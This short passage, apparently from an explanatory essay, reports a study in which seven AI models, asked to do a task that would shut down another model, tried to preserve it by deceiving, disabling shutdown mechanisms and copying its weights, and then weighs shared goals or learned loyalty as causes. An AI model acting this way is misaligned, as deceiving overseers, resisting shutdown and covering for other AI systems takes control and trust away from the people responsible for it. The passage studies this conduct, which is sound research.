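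Some models also protect other models. Fortune (2026) reported in April that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a task that would cause another model to be shut down. All seven tried to preserve the other model, and the researchers described models using deception, disabling shutdown mechanisms and copying the other model's weights, the numbers that define it. A drive to keep oneself running does not explain this, and neither does a wish to finish the assigned task, since the models defied their instructions.

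A model might protect another model because they share a goal, as in Yudkowsky's line of code from 1999, which tells an agent to protect any entity that shares its goal. It might also have learned loyalty from human text, where loyalty appears throughout. Researchers could test these explanations by telling a model that the other model has an opposing goal. If it still protects the other model, a shared goal cannot be the reason.
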